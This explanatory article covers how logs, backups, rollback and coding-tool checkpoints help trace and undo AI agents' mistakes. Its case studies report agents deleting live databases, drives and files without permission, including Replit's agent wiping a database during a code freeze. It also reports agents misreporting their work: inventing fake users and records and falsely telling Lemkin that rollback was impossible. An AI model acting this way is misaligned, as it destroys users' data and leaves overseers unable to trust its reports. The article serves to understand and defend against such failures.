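# Logs, backups and rollback for AI agents: tracing and reversing an agent's mistakes

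## What logs, backups and rollback do when software agents act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often without a person approving each step. People use agents to write and run code, manage cloud servers, sort email and tidy folders. System administrators built logs, backups and rollback decades before agents existed, to cope with failing disks, faulty scripts and commands typed into the wrong window. A log lets people find out what happened, a backup keeps another copy of the data, and rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. When an agent deletes a database without being asked to, how much the owner loses depends largely on which of these they had set up and whether the agent could access them too.

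### How an agent comes to run a command

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that sends it the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. One tool might run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Another might send requests to a cloud provider's API, the interface that lets other programs use its services. To use a tool, the model outputs a request in a set format, known as a tool call, which might name the tool `run_command` and give the argument `rm -r old_build`. The software extracts the request, applies any approval rules the user has set, and executes it. It then adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an output without a tool call. A long task can take hundreds of cycles.

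An agent often has no account of its own. A shell command normally runs with the rights of the person who started the agent, so it can delete whatever that person can delete. An API request carries a token, a string that works like a password. The operator may have given the agent the token, or the agent may have found it in a configuration file. The receiving service checks that the token's scope (the resources and operations it permits) covers the request, but it cannot check whether the token's owner wanted the request. In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, the agent used a broadly scoped token, according to *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harm from AI systems.

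The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* includes a simpler example, which the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported in July 2026. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to generate made-up records for testing on his own machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup step, which executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`. This command empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The setting for the test database's address contained the live database's address instead. Such an address normally includes the login, so the cleanup needed nothing else to delete the live data. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

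### Three questions after a bad action

The owner of a damaged system needs to know what happened, whether the data still exists, and whether the system can return to a correct state. They may be able to answer one of these questions fully and the others not at all.

A developer who used Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, described such a situation on Reddit in September 2026. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One of the copies contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the agent wrote its own cleanup script, which checked for linked folders but not in the directories nested below them. The script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. It also deleted the stored file contents of Git, the program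 that kept the project's version history. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, Git's index survived, so the developer still had a list of thousands of filenames but could not recover the files' contents from Git. This account comes from one Reddit post, since deleted, and the AI Incident Database notes that nobody has independently verified it.

Two kinds of record help to establish what happened. An audit log records who did what to which resource and when, and is kept so that others can check it later. A trace links the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results of one agent run. In a case like Lemos's, an audit log on the database server could contain the command that emptied the table, listed under the account the tests used, but it would not contain the request for test data that led to that command. The trace would contain the request, but of the deletion it might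 show only that the agent had started a cleanup, because the destructive command was inside the cleanup code. An investigator wants both records and a way to match them. Researchers have proposed specific fields for this, as in the Agent Flight Recorder design.

Records of commands, including full logs of an agent's tool calls, can also expose passwords and access tokens. Claude Code reportedly stored commands that users had approved for reuse, along with any passwords or tokens in them, in settings files that some users then published. According to the AI Incident Database's November 2026 summary, researchers found 31,088 distinct secrets in such files on the code-sharing site GitHub, 5,343 of which worked at the time.

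### Kinds of copy

Whether the data still exists depends on what kind of copy the owner kept. People use "backup" for several kinds of copy, which fail in different ways.

A snapshot is a copy of stored data at one moment. Many systems make snapshots quickly by storing only what has changed since the previous one, and they often keep them on the same disk or in the same cloud account as the original. A command that removes the disk may then remove the snapshots too. An independent backup is a copy that the credentials and commands able to delete the original cannot reach. A copy in another country is not independent if the agent's token can delete both it and the original. With an immutable backup, no account, including the owner's, can change or delete the copy before a set date. This protects the copy if an administrator's token is misused, but it also means the owner can't free the storage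 early.

With soft delete, a service marks data as deleted but erases it only after a waiting period, which leaves time to undo a mistaken deletion. It doesn't help if a command bypasses the waiting period or if nobody notices the mistake before the period ends.

Services that keep old versions of files give similar protection. In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to a message saying that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reported that he recovered everything from the version history of Dropbox, a file-synchronisation service. Without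 that history, synchronisation would have been a poor safeguard, because it ordinarily copies a deletion to every connected device.

Point-in-time recovery rebuilds a database as it was at a chosen moment. It needs a base copy and a continuous log of every later change. To restore the data, the database software loads the base copy and replays the changes up to just before the damage. This change log differs from an audit log because it records what changed in the data, but often not who asked for the change.

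Administrators judge a restore by how much recent data it loses (the recovery point) and how long it takes (the recovery time). Suppose an online bookshop receives 40 orders an hour from 09:00 and none at night. Every night at 02:00 it copies its database to a separate account. At 14:30 an agent deletes the database, and staff restore the copy between 15:00 and 17:00. The recovery time is two hours. The recovery point is twelve and a half hours before the deletion, and the shop has lost the records of 220 orders (five and a half hours of trade at 40 an hour).

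If the shop also sends its change log to the separate account every five minutes, most recently at 14:26, staff can rebuild the database as of 14:26, losing four minutes of data, or two or three orders. Replaying the changes adds forty minutes, which brings the recovery time to two hours and forty minutes, but most shops would gladly accept a longer recovery to lose less data.

### Getting back to a correct state

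A deletion is an easy case in one respect, because somebody notices it. Suppose the bookshop's agent overwrites prices at 11:00 and nobody notices until 14:30. Rollback discards everything done after the saved state, so returning to 10:59 would restore the right prices but lose 140 genuine orders. If a log contains each book's old price, staff can restore the prices and keep the orders, but the shop will still owe refunds to customers it overcharged. Such a refund is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one without erasing it.

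This kind of repair requires a record of the old values. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC, in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, recommends giving critical tasks such as database updates to a fixed script and using the agent for broader planning. The script can use specified credentials, follow known steps and write an "undo file" with either the original state or the exact inverse operation. CJ Combs, a consultant at Columbus, described another arrangement for a cleaning company whose agent might overwrite good records. A second agent collects new records in a temporary buffer, and an employee is notified and can undo the mistake. These are practitioners' recommendations, and neither man offered measurements of how well they work.

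Some effects of an agent's actions fall outside what its owner can back up. The data-security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that it says reverses agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Its general manager for AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo. Rubrik has little reason to exaggerate that limit, since it sells rollback. Similarly, restoring a sender's mailbox doesn't affect the copy of an email that the recipient has already read.

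### What agents change

All of this would apply to a careless employee or a faulty script. Agents make parts of it worse.

Software agents act fast. The September deletion removed more than 450 live files a second and finished before anyone could have read a warning. Ordinary scripts run just as fast, but a person has usually read or tested them beforehand, whereas this agent wrote its script in the middle of the job. In practice, a person can only step in before such a command starts, and after that the files can only be recovered from copies.

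Agents also take many steps, and most are fine. In the September task, ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. Even a person who approves each command can miss the bad one, because its name may sound harmless. In July 2026 another developer reported that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had used `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The agent gave the command the live database's address instead of a disposable database's, and the software deleted all 22 tables. The developer had granted the agent access to the live system, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database.

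An agent that works through its user's account has all the permissions of that account, so its mistakes can do more damage. They are also harder to trace, because the audit log will usually record both the agent's and the user's actions under the user's name. Operators can avoid this by giving the agent a separate identity with a narrow token scope, though this takes some effort to set up and limits what the agent can do.

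When people ask an agent what it has just done, the answer is more model output. It may draw on the actual results of the tool calls, or it may be fluent but false. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database and wrote to the user, Jason Lemkin, that the data could not be restored. Replit then restored it from checkpoints (saved states of the project), the company's spokesman told IT Brew. Claude's message to Baude, by contrast, was right about the deletion. Both messages were similarly contrite, so their tone did not show which was accurate. An owner who needs to know what survives has to check the storage or a log that the model did not write.

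### How often people report such losses

On 28 November 2026, the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* contained at least ten entries on agents that deleted data or tried to delete it. The last column gives the number of reports, mostly news articles, for each entry.

| Entry | Agent | Reported loss | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1152 | Replit's agent | Production database of the company SaaStr | 5 |
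| 1424 | Claude Code | DataTalks.Club's infrastructure, database and snapshots | 2 |
| 1433 | Google Antigravity | A user's entire D: drive | 2 |
| 1441 | Claude Cowork | A folder with 15 years of family photos | 1 |
| 1469 | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | PocketOS's production database | 3 |
| 1542 | OpenClaw | Summer Yue's emails (attempted) | 1 |
| 1671 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Most files in Matt Shumer's home directory | 4 |
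| 1672 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bruno Lemos's production database | 4 |
| 1676 | Claude Opus 5 | A live database for a personal project | 3 |
| 1719 | Claude Code | 48,218 project files and their version history | 1 |

Three of the ten are based on a single report. By then, entry numbers in the database, which covers all kinds of AI harm, had passed 1,800.

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a much larger collection that software assembles from the news. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards of all kinds, and at least eight of its entries concern data loss caused by agents. Most of those eight repeat events in the table, so they should not be added to the ten already counted. The monitor also splits and merges events unpredictably. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and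 Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several developers' losses in one entry. The case of Summer Yue, a director at Meta whose OpenClaw agent ignored her orders to stop, has its own entry in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), and seems to appear again five days later in the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026). The two collections also disagree about her case, since the OECD reports hundreds of deleted emails and the other database's title mentions only an attempt.

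A larger weakness is that the OECD's machine-written summaries can leave out the recovery. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) gives the outcome as "permanent data loss", although Replit reversed the deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* says the founder of DataTalks.Club lost all that data, but TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reported that Amazon's cloud service, AWS, restored it. A count of these entries therefore includes deletions that disrupted the owner's work but caused no permanent data loss.

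Press reports can also blame an agent when none was involved. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Outlets abroad repeated the claim, including Digital Trends in *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. TV4 is not neutral, but *Aftonbladet*'s sources were anonymous and nobody has published evidence of an agent, so the case should not be counted as a deletion by an agent. Tom's Hardware still listed it as one when it covered Baude's lost syllabus.

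Neither collection gives a rate, because neither includes the number of agents in use or the number of runs that ended without harm. Both also depend on press reports and public posts. A company that quietly restores its database has no reason to tell a journalist, while screenshots of an agent's apology are popular, so the bias could run in either direction. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security vendor Cyera claims a far higher figure of 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That figure is Cyera's own and covers damage in general, and the company sells protection against such damage.

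## Replit, July 2025: an agent deletes a database and misreports whether it can be restored

Replit runs an online service where people build apps by describing them in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, sets up a database and runs the app on Replit's servers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, tried to build an app for that community this way and posted about it on X almost every day. The agent deleted his database although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrote that he could not restore the database, but he later did.

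### From the first posts to the rollback

Lemkin numbered the days of his project, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates Day 4 to 13 July and Day 8 to 17 July. He was building a front end (the pages people use to work with a system) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reported that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

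*Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* (Gil) reports that by Day 4, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. It had also produced false reports and added people who did not exist. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A company would normally enforce a freeze by withdrawing permission to publish changes, but Lemkin could only write instructions to the model. A project file contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and according to SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent could still write to the database throughout, and SaaStr concludes that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible.

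The agent deleted the database on Day 8. In its first message about the loss, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), it said the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin's last login. In a later message, it admitted to deleting the database without permission, named the command, `npm run db:push`, and said the loss included records for 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

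Lemkin then asked whether the database could be restored. The agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback did not support databases. In posts of 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Lemkin reported that the deletion had happened the day before and wrote, "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The records were therefore missing for about a day at most. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered them himself, while Fast Company credited Replit.

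Hackaday is therefore wrong that Replit had no rollback and that "everything was lost". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page is more accurate, since it mentions a delayed recovery, though it also refers to "significant data loss". None of these accounts gives the time of the checkpoint Lemkin used, and the rollback may have erased some recent changes.

### The fabricated records

Many articles connect the deletion with about 4,000 fictional users that the agent had created. SFist reported that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, and the OECD's summary makes the same connection. But Lemkin's posts put the fake data first. He complained in his Day 8 post that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data", and reported the deletion only afterwards. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* gives the same order, and Gil describes invented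 people in the system by Day 4.

The figure of 4,000 fake users appears in a Cybernews article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The article quotes a LinkedIn video in which Lemkin said he had worked for 80 hours "last week" and the agent had lied to him all weekend. Day 4 was a Sunday, and SaaStr puts the deletion after more than 100 hours of work, so he was probably describing the weekend before the deletion. The exact day the fabrication began is uncertain, but it was before the deletion, and no first-hand source presents the fake records as an attempt to hide it. Lemkin did complain separately that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, but that complaint could refer to the message that the database "appears empty" rather than to the fake users.

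It is less clear why the agent made the records. Lemkin believed it was hiding bugs and cited its admission that it had lied on purpose, though that admission is also model output. Programmers often fill an unfinished app with sample records so its pages have something to show, and a model trained on their code may do the same without being asked. Passing off invented results as real would be a fault in either case. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

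### What Replit's checkpoints saved

Replit's checkpoints already covered databases when the agent said they didn't. Two months earlier, Replit's *May 16, 2025* release notes had announced "time travel" through a project's history. Soto (2025) described the mechanism in *Replit App History*, on the website of Neon, the company that hosted Replit's databases. Neon keeps a history of all changes to a database, typically for up to seven days, and can present the database as it stood at any moment in that period. Replit saves versions of the project's files as Git commits. A checkpoint pairs a commit with a moment in the database's history and includes the agent's memory at that moment.

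When a user previews a checkpoint from, say, three days ago, Replit has Neon create a branch of the database as it was then. The branch shares stored data with the original and saves only later differences separately. Neon connects it to a temporary server, so nothing the user does in the preview affects the live data. Replit then loads the matching commit and builds the old version of the app. If the user decides to roll back, Replit makes the branch the app's main database, replacing the damaged one.

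If this description is accurate, the agent's claim to have destroyed every version was implausible, because a command that empties a database adds one more change to the history and leaves the earlier states in place. Soto was promoting a Neon product, but Lemkin's rollback supports the claim that earlier states survived. Replit's quick-start guide at the time, which The Stack quotes, also listed database changes among the things a rollback would revert.

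Besides discarding later work, a rollback could only reach as far back as the history Replit still kept, and it restored any errors the database contained at that point. Any invented people still in Lemkin's database just before the deletion would have come back with the real ones. He would have had to return to the first days of the project to remove them by rollback, losing most of his work. Replit could restore the database because it managed both the app's code and its data, whereas checkpoints in coding tools on a user's own computer often cover only files.

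### What Replit changed

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data. He called this "unacceptable" and announced several changes.

Replit's main change after the deletion was to give all new apps a separate development database, where the agent can experiment, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported. Until then, Replit apps had used a single database for both development and production, according to a Replit announcement that PulseAugur quotes. Lemkin had not known this. The idea predates the incident, since a Plushcap summary of Replit's May 2025 security post mentions the separation.

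According to Replit's *Production Databases*, part of its 2026 documentation, the agent can no longer modify a production database. Its changes to the development database can still reach production, however, because when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deletes a column of phone numbers during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live phone numbers are deleted too. Replit offers a preview for catching such changes and a point-in-time restore for undoing them. If a user removes a production database, Replit keeps it for seven days before erasing it.

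A checkpoint still saves the database, but according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the data alone unless the user selects "Database" under the additional options. Even then, it restores only the development database, and the production database needs its own point-in-time restore. Leaving the data alone by default lets someone undo a bad page design without losing a day's records. But a user who has just lost data could click the rollback button, see the old code return and wrongly conclude that the data can't be recovered.

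Replit also added Plan Mode, in which a user can discuss a project with the agent without the agent changing the code. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it was an enforced code freeze. The mode protects the code only while the user stays in it, and the agent can change code again in the default Build mode.

The last change concerned the false statement about recovery. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, and Replit's spokesman told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated". Replit announced in its release notes of 1 August 2025 that the agent could now consult the documentation, and listed "rollback suggestions" in its *August 8, 2025* release notes. These announcements don't include figures on how often the agent now answers such questions correctly.

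### What an agent's own account is worth

Access to the documentation helps an agent describe what Replit's product can do, but not answer a user who asks what the agent did last night and why, because the documentation doesn't contain that information.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the model generated new text from the conversation so far. That conversation normally includes earlier tool calls, so the model could copy the command's name from it, unless the software had shortened or dropped that part. The conversation does not include the calculations that led the model to choose the command. If the model wrote down its reasoning at the time, it can refer to that, though the written reasoning may be incomplete. Otherwise, it has to produce an explanation that fits the transcript, much as it would for another model's transcript.

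In Lemkin's transcript, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", according to Fortune, although the project was in its second week. It may have meant the work of collecting the contacts, but nothing in the published messages suggests this. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" after its queries returned no results. If so, the database looked empty before the agent ran the command. Something else may have emptied it, or the queries may have been faulty.

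The command's name doesn't show what it did. `npm run` executes whatever script the project lists under the given name, and `db:push` usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which may or may not delete data. Finding out would require the script and the database's timestamped log. Masad promised a postmortem, but neither he nor Lemkin appears to have published such a log. Masad's confirmation is still strong evidence that the agent deleted the data, because his company could check its own servers, but the only evidence for the "panic" is the agent's own text.

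The reported size of the loss may also come from the agent. SaaStr's account gives 1,206 executive records and "1,196+" company profiles, the same figures as the agent's message, including the plus sign. A count of the restored rows would have given an exact number.

How people question an agent also affects what it writes. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* reports that Lemkin berated the agent and asked it to write an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke considers it a really bad idea to force such admissions. They are also poor evidence, because a model that has just been accused of something will often confess to it. The agent also rated the damage at 95 out of 100 on a "data catastrophe" scale, but it did not base this number on any measurement. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) adds that a model may describe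 its own capabilities differently each time it is asked the same question. An investigator could use this as a rough test by putting one neutral question to several copies of the same conversation. If the explanations conflict, at least some are wrong, though agreement would not prove them right.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, or the answer itself in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

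The study gave test questions to early-2025 models, and newer agents may do better. It examined reasoning that the models wrote before they answered, and it counted omissions rather than invented reasons, so it doesn't measure how often a confession is false. It does show that a model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out a cause the researchers had planted, and a reader with only the explanation would not notice the omission.

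An investigator can use an agent's account to decide where to look, even if the account is unreliable. Lemkin's agent named a command, which anyone with access to the server could search for in minutes instead of reading nine days of logs. A wrong lead does little harm if the investigator checks it before acting on it. The same applies to the written "confession" of the agent in the PocketOS deletion. Such accounts are most useful for commands, file names and times, which can be checked against a log, unlike a statement such as "I panicked".

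The reply is weaker for statements about recovery, because an owner who believes them may stop trying to restore the data. If an agent wrongly says a rollback will work, the owner wastes an attempt, but if it wrongly says a rollback is impossible, the owner may wait until the history has expired, which on Replit could take only a week. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement. Believing it did him little harm, since he tried the rollback anyway.

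A rollback on Replit returns the agent's conversation and memory to the checkpoint along with the files, so the restored agent can't see any record of the deletion. Anyone who wants to question the agent about it or compare its account with the server's log should save the full conversation before rolling back.

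## Files deleted on a user's own computer, and what the checkpoints in coding tools cover

When an agent works on a user's own computer rather than on a service like Replit's, the data has no history unless the user or the coding tool has set one up. Four days after Lemkin lost his database, Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes a Mashable report that describes Gupta as a product lead at the security firm Cyware, not a developer, who was trying out vibe coding.

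### Gupta's folder move

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July 2025. Gupta had a folder of experiments made with Claude Code. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder and move its contents to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

The agent couldn't rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, with the path `..\anuraag_xyz project`. The two dots stand for the parent folder, so the new folder would have been outside the project. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command failed to create the folder, but the agent carried on as if it existed.

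Next, the agent ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk matches every file in the current folder but not its subfolders, which the agent then tried to move individually. When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the changes. It tried to move the files back, found nothing, and wrote, "I have lost your data."

Gupta's explanation depends on how the `move` command handles a missing destination folder. `move` puts a file inside the folder if it exists, but otherwise uses the last part of the destination path as the file's new name. Suppose the project contains `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, and the folder is missing. Moving `a.txt` renames it to `anuraag_xyz project`. `b.txt` then gets the same name and overwrites it, and `c.txt` overwrites `b.txt`, so only the contents of `c.txt` remain, under the wrong name.

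This explanation is doubtful, though WinBuzzer repeated it as fact. In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, a reader quoted Gupta's caveat that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command-line tool and had written the analysis with AI help. According to Microsoft's documentation, `move` prompts for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of stored commands). Another reader pointed out that Windows reports an error instead of moving several files onto a single file name.

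The AI Incident Database's editors link to a transcript described as the "full powershell conversation", so the agent may instead have used PowerShell, a newer Windows command line. In PowerShell, `move` is short for `Move-Item`. Older Microsoft documentation describes almost the same situation. If the destination folder is missing, `Move-Item` renames the first file to the folder's name, then reports that this file already exists. The other files stay where they were.

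So neither command, run in the ordinary way, should have overwritten the files one after another. That could still have happened if Gemini CLI passed the files to a batch script one at a time. But overwriting should have left one file with the new name, and a reader found no such file in the published output. Another reader suspected that the move had worked and that the agent then looked for the new folder in the wrong place, though Gupta couldn't find the folder either. Gupta reported a real loss, but its cause is unproven.

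### Checking the result after each write

Gupta's main criticism, that the agent never checked whether `mkdir` had worked, is better supported. Programmers call such a check read-after-write. After changing something, the program reads it back and compares it with the intended result.

The simplest check is to read the exit code, a number that every command returns when it finishes, with zero normally meaning success. Another is to list the parent folder's contents and look for the new folder. If `mkdir` did fail, either check would have revealed it before the agent moved any files.

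The listing is the better of the two, because the agent may not receive the exit code or the error message. One Hacker News reader had seen coding tools that didn't show the model whether a terminal command had failed, or that cut the command's output so short that it was useless.

A check after the first move would have limited the damage even if the agent had skipped the earlier checks. The agent would have expected `a.txt` inside a folder. If it had found a file called `anuraag_xyz project` instead, it could have stopped and undone the mistake with one rename. By Gupta's account, the contents of `a.txt` were gone after the second move. An agent can avoid this risk by copying the files, comparing the number and size of the copies with the originals, and deleting the originals only if they match.

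These checks would have been useful even if Gupta's explanation is wrong. If the files had arrived safely, listing the destination's contents would have shown them, and the agent would have had no reason to report a loss.

The agent wrote that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, yet it had just sent the files there with a shell command. If its claim was accurate, it could write to a place that it could not read. An agent in that situation should stop before moving the files and ask the user for access or a different destination.

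### The Antigravity deletion

Checking after each write doesn't help if the first write destroys everything. In late November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer who gave his name as Tassos M was using Antigravity, Google's coding application, to build a small program for rating and sorting photos. According to Windows Central, he needed to restart the program's server, which meant deleting its cache (temporary files the program can recreate), and he asked the agent to do it.

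The AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything beneath it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The path should have pointed to the project's cache, but `d:\` is the top of the D: drive. Files deleted this way don't go to the Windows Recycle Bin. The agent apologised and suggested recovery software, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, but the software recovered little.

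Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted part of the blame and blamed Google for the rest, because it had built a system without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, most of the lost files were already backed up on another drive.

Google told reporters that it was aware of the report and was investigating, which doesn't confirm the cause. The evidence for the deletion and the command comes from Tassos's posts and video and from the agent's own review of its logs. This is stronger than an unsupported claim, but nobody outside has published an examination of the machine. There is even less evidence for a similar complaint on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, which claims that Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive on 21 July 2026.

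To prevent such a deletion, the software has to check the command before running it. It can work out the full path, list what the command would remove, and refuse if the path is a whole drive or lies outside the project. Some developers also run the agent in a container, an isolated environment where it can access only the project folder. A container would have protected the rest of the D: drive but, as one Hacker News reader noted, not Gupta's files, because they were in the folder the agent was supposed to work on.

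### When coding tools save a checkpoint

Several coding tools save checkpoints so that users can undo an agent's changes. The tools differ in what triggers a checkpoint and in how much they copy.

Claude Code copies individual files. According to Anthropic's documentation, it creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and tracks the files that the agent changes with its editing tools. An editing tool receives the file's name before changing anything, so Claude Code can identify which file to copy. A shell command doesn't come with a list of the files it will change. For example, `python cleanup.py` could change one file or fifty thousand, depending on the script's code. Claude Code therefore doesn't track changes made by shell commands, and users can't rewind them.

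When the user approves a tool that edits files, Gemini CLI first saves the whole project in what Google's *Checkpointing* calls a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the user's own. It also saves the conversation and the tool call it was about to run. After a restore, it proposes that tool call again, and the user can run, change or ignore it.

The table follows Anthropic's documentation as of 22 September 2026 and Google's as of 14 August 2026.

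| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|
| When the software saves a checkpoint | At every user prompt | Before an approved file-editing tool runs |
| What it copies | Files that the editing tools change | The whole project |
| Where it keeps the copies | With the session; folder not stated | In the user's home folder |
| On by default | Yes | No |
| How long the copies last | The latest 100 checkpoints in a session, until about 30 days after the session last saved one | Not stated |
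| Changes by shell commands | Not covered | Reversible only if an earlier checkpoint contains the files |
| Files outside the project | Not stated | Not covered |
| Databases and remote services | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row and Gemini CLI's entry for shell commands are inferences from how the features work, since neither company addresses these points directly. Neither tool can reverse changes to a database on a server or a cloud account, or recall a sent email. However, some small databases, such as SQLite, consist of a single file, and Gemini CLI's copy should include that file if it is in the project folder. Restored code may also no longer match the database it uses, a problem that Replit's hosted checkpoints avoided by saving both together.

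Gemini CLI's checkpoints would probably not have saved Gupta's files. He would have had to switch them on first, and even then, shell commands such as `mkdir` and `move` don't trigger a checkpoint under the rules Google now describes. Users can switch the feature on only in a settings file, because Google removed the command-line option in version 0.11.0.

Claude Code's checkpoints miss even some ordinary edits. The main agent can give part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions, and rewinding usually doesn't undo the subagent's edits. Anthropic recommends using Git to reverse them. When rewinding, Claude Code also skips symbolic links and hard links, which let one file appear in several places, and shows a warning with the number of files skipped. Checkpoints normally don't cover changes the user makes in another program either.

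The tools also save checkpoints at different times. If one prompt leads to fifty edits, Claude Code has a single checkpoint from before all of them, so the user can't keep the first forty by rewinding. Gemini CLI saves a checkpoint before each edit. However, Claude Code lets the user restore the files and keep the conversation, which preserves the agent's record of what went wrong.

Claude Code's rewind menu shows the option to restore code only if the software has tracked a file change since the selected prompt. If the agent has just deleted a folder and that option is missing, the checkpoint can't bring the folder back, and the user should look for another copy.

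The lack of checkpoints for shell commands matters because agents often use the shell for jobs that an editing tool could do. One Hacker News reader asked Claude to remove one function from a file, and the agent deleted the whole file with `rm`, the standard deletion command. Checkpoints would not cover the cleanup script in the September 2026 deletion either. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit have the same problem. According to Anthropic's documentation of December 2025, the kit's checkpoints cover three editing tools but not shell commands.

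Other companies have chosen designs close to Google's. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental feature of Amazon's coding agent that also uses a shadow Git repository and that users must enable. Tabnine's command-line agent also leaves checkpoints off by default, and if Git is not installed, it saves nothing and gives no warning. Before any real work, it is worth taking a minute to test checkpoints by letting the agent make a trivial edit and then trying to restore the file.

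### One edit and one deleted folder

Suppose a developer is working on a shop's website. Last night she committed the project to Git, which saved its state at that point. The commit included `prices.py` and an `images` folder with 30 pictures. This morning she added ten more pictures at 09:00 and edited `prices.py` by hand between 09:15 and 09:45. She hasn't committed these changes. Her computer backs up to an external disk every hour, most recently at 09:30.

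At 10:00 she asks an agent to tidy the project. The agent changes `prices.py` with its editing tool and then runs `rm -r images`, which deletes the folder and all 40 pictures.

| Source of the copy | `prices.py` | `images` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code checkpoint | As it was at 10:00 | Nothing |
| Gemini CLI, checkpoints on | As it was at 10:00 | All 40 pictures |
| Gemini CLI, default settings | Nothing | Nothing |
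| Git | Last night's version | 30 pictures |
| Hourly backup | As it was at 09:30 | All 40 pictures |

With Claude Code, she can still recover everything by rewinding `prices.py` to 10:00 and taking the pictures from the backup. If she restored the whole project from the backup, she would lose fifteen minutes of her own work on the prices.
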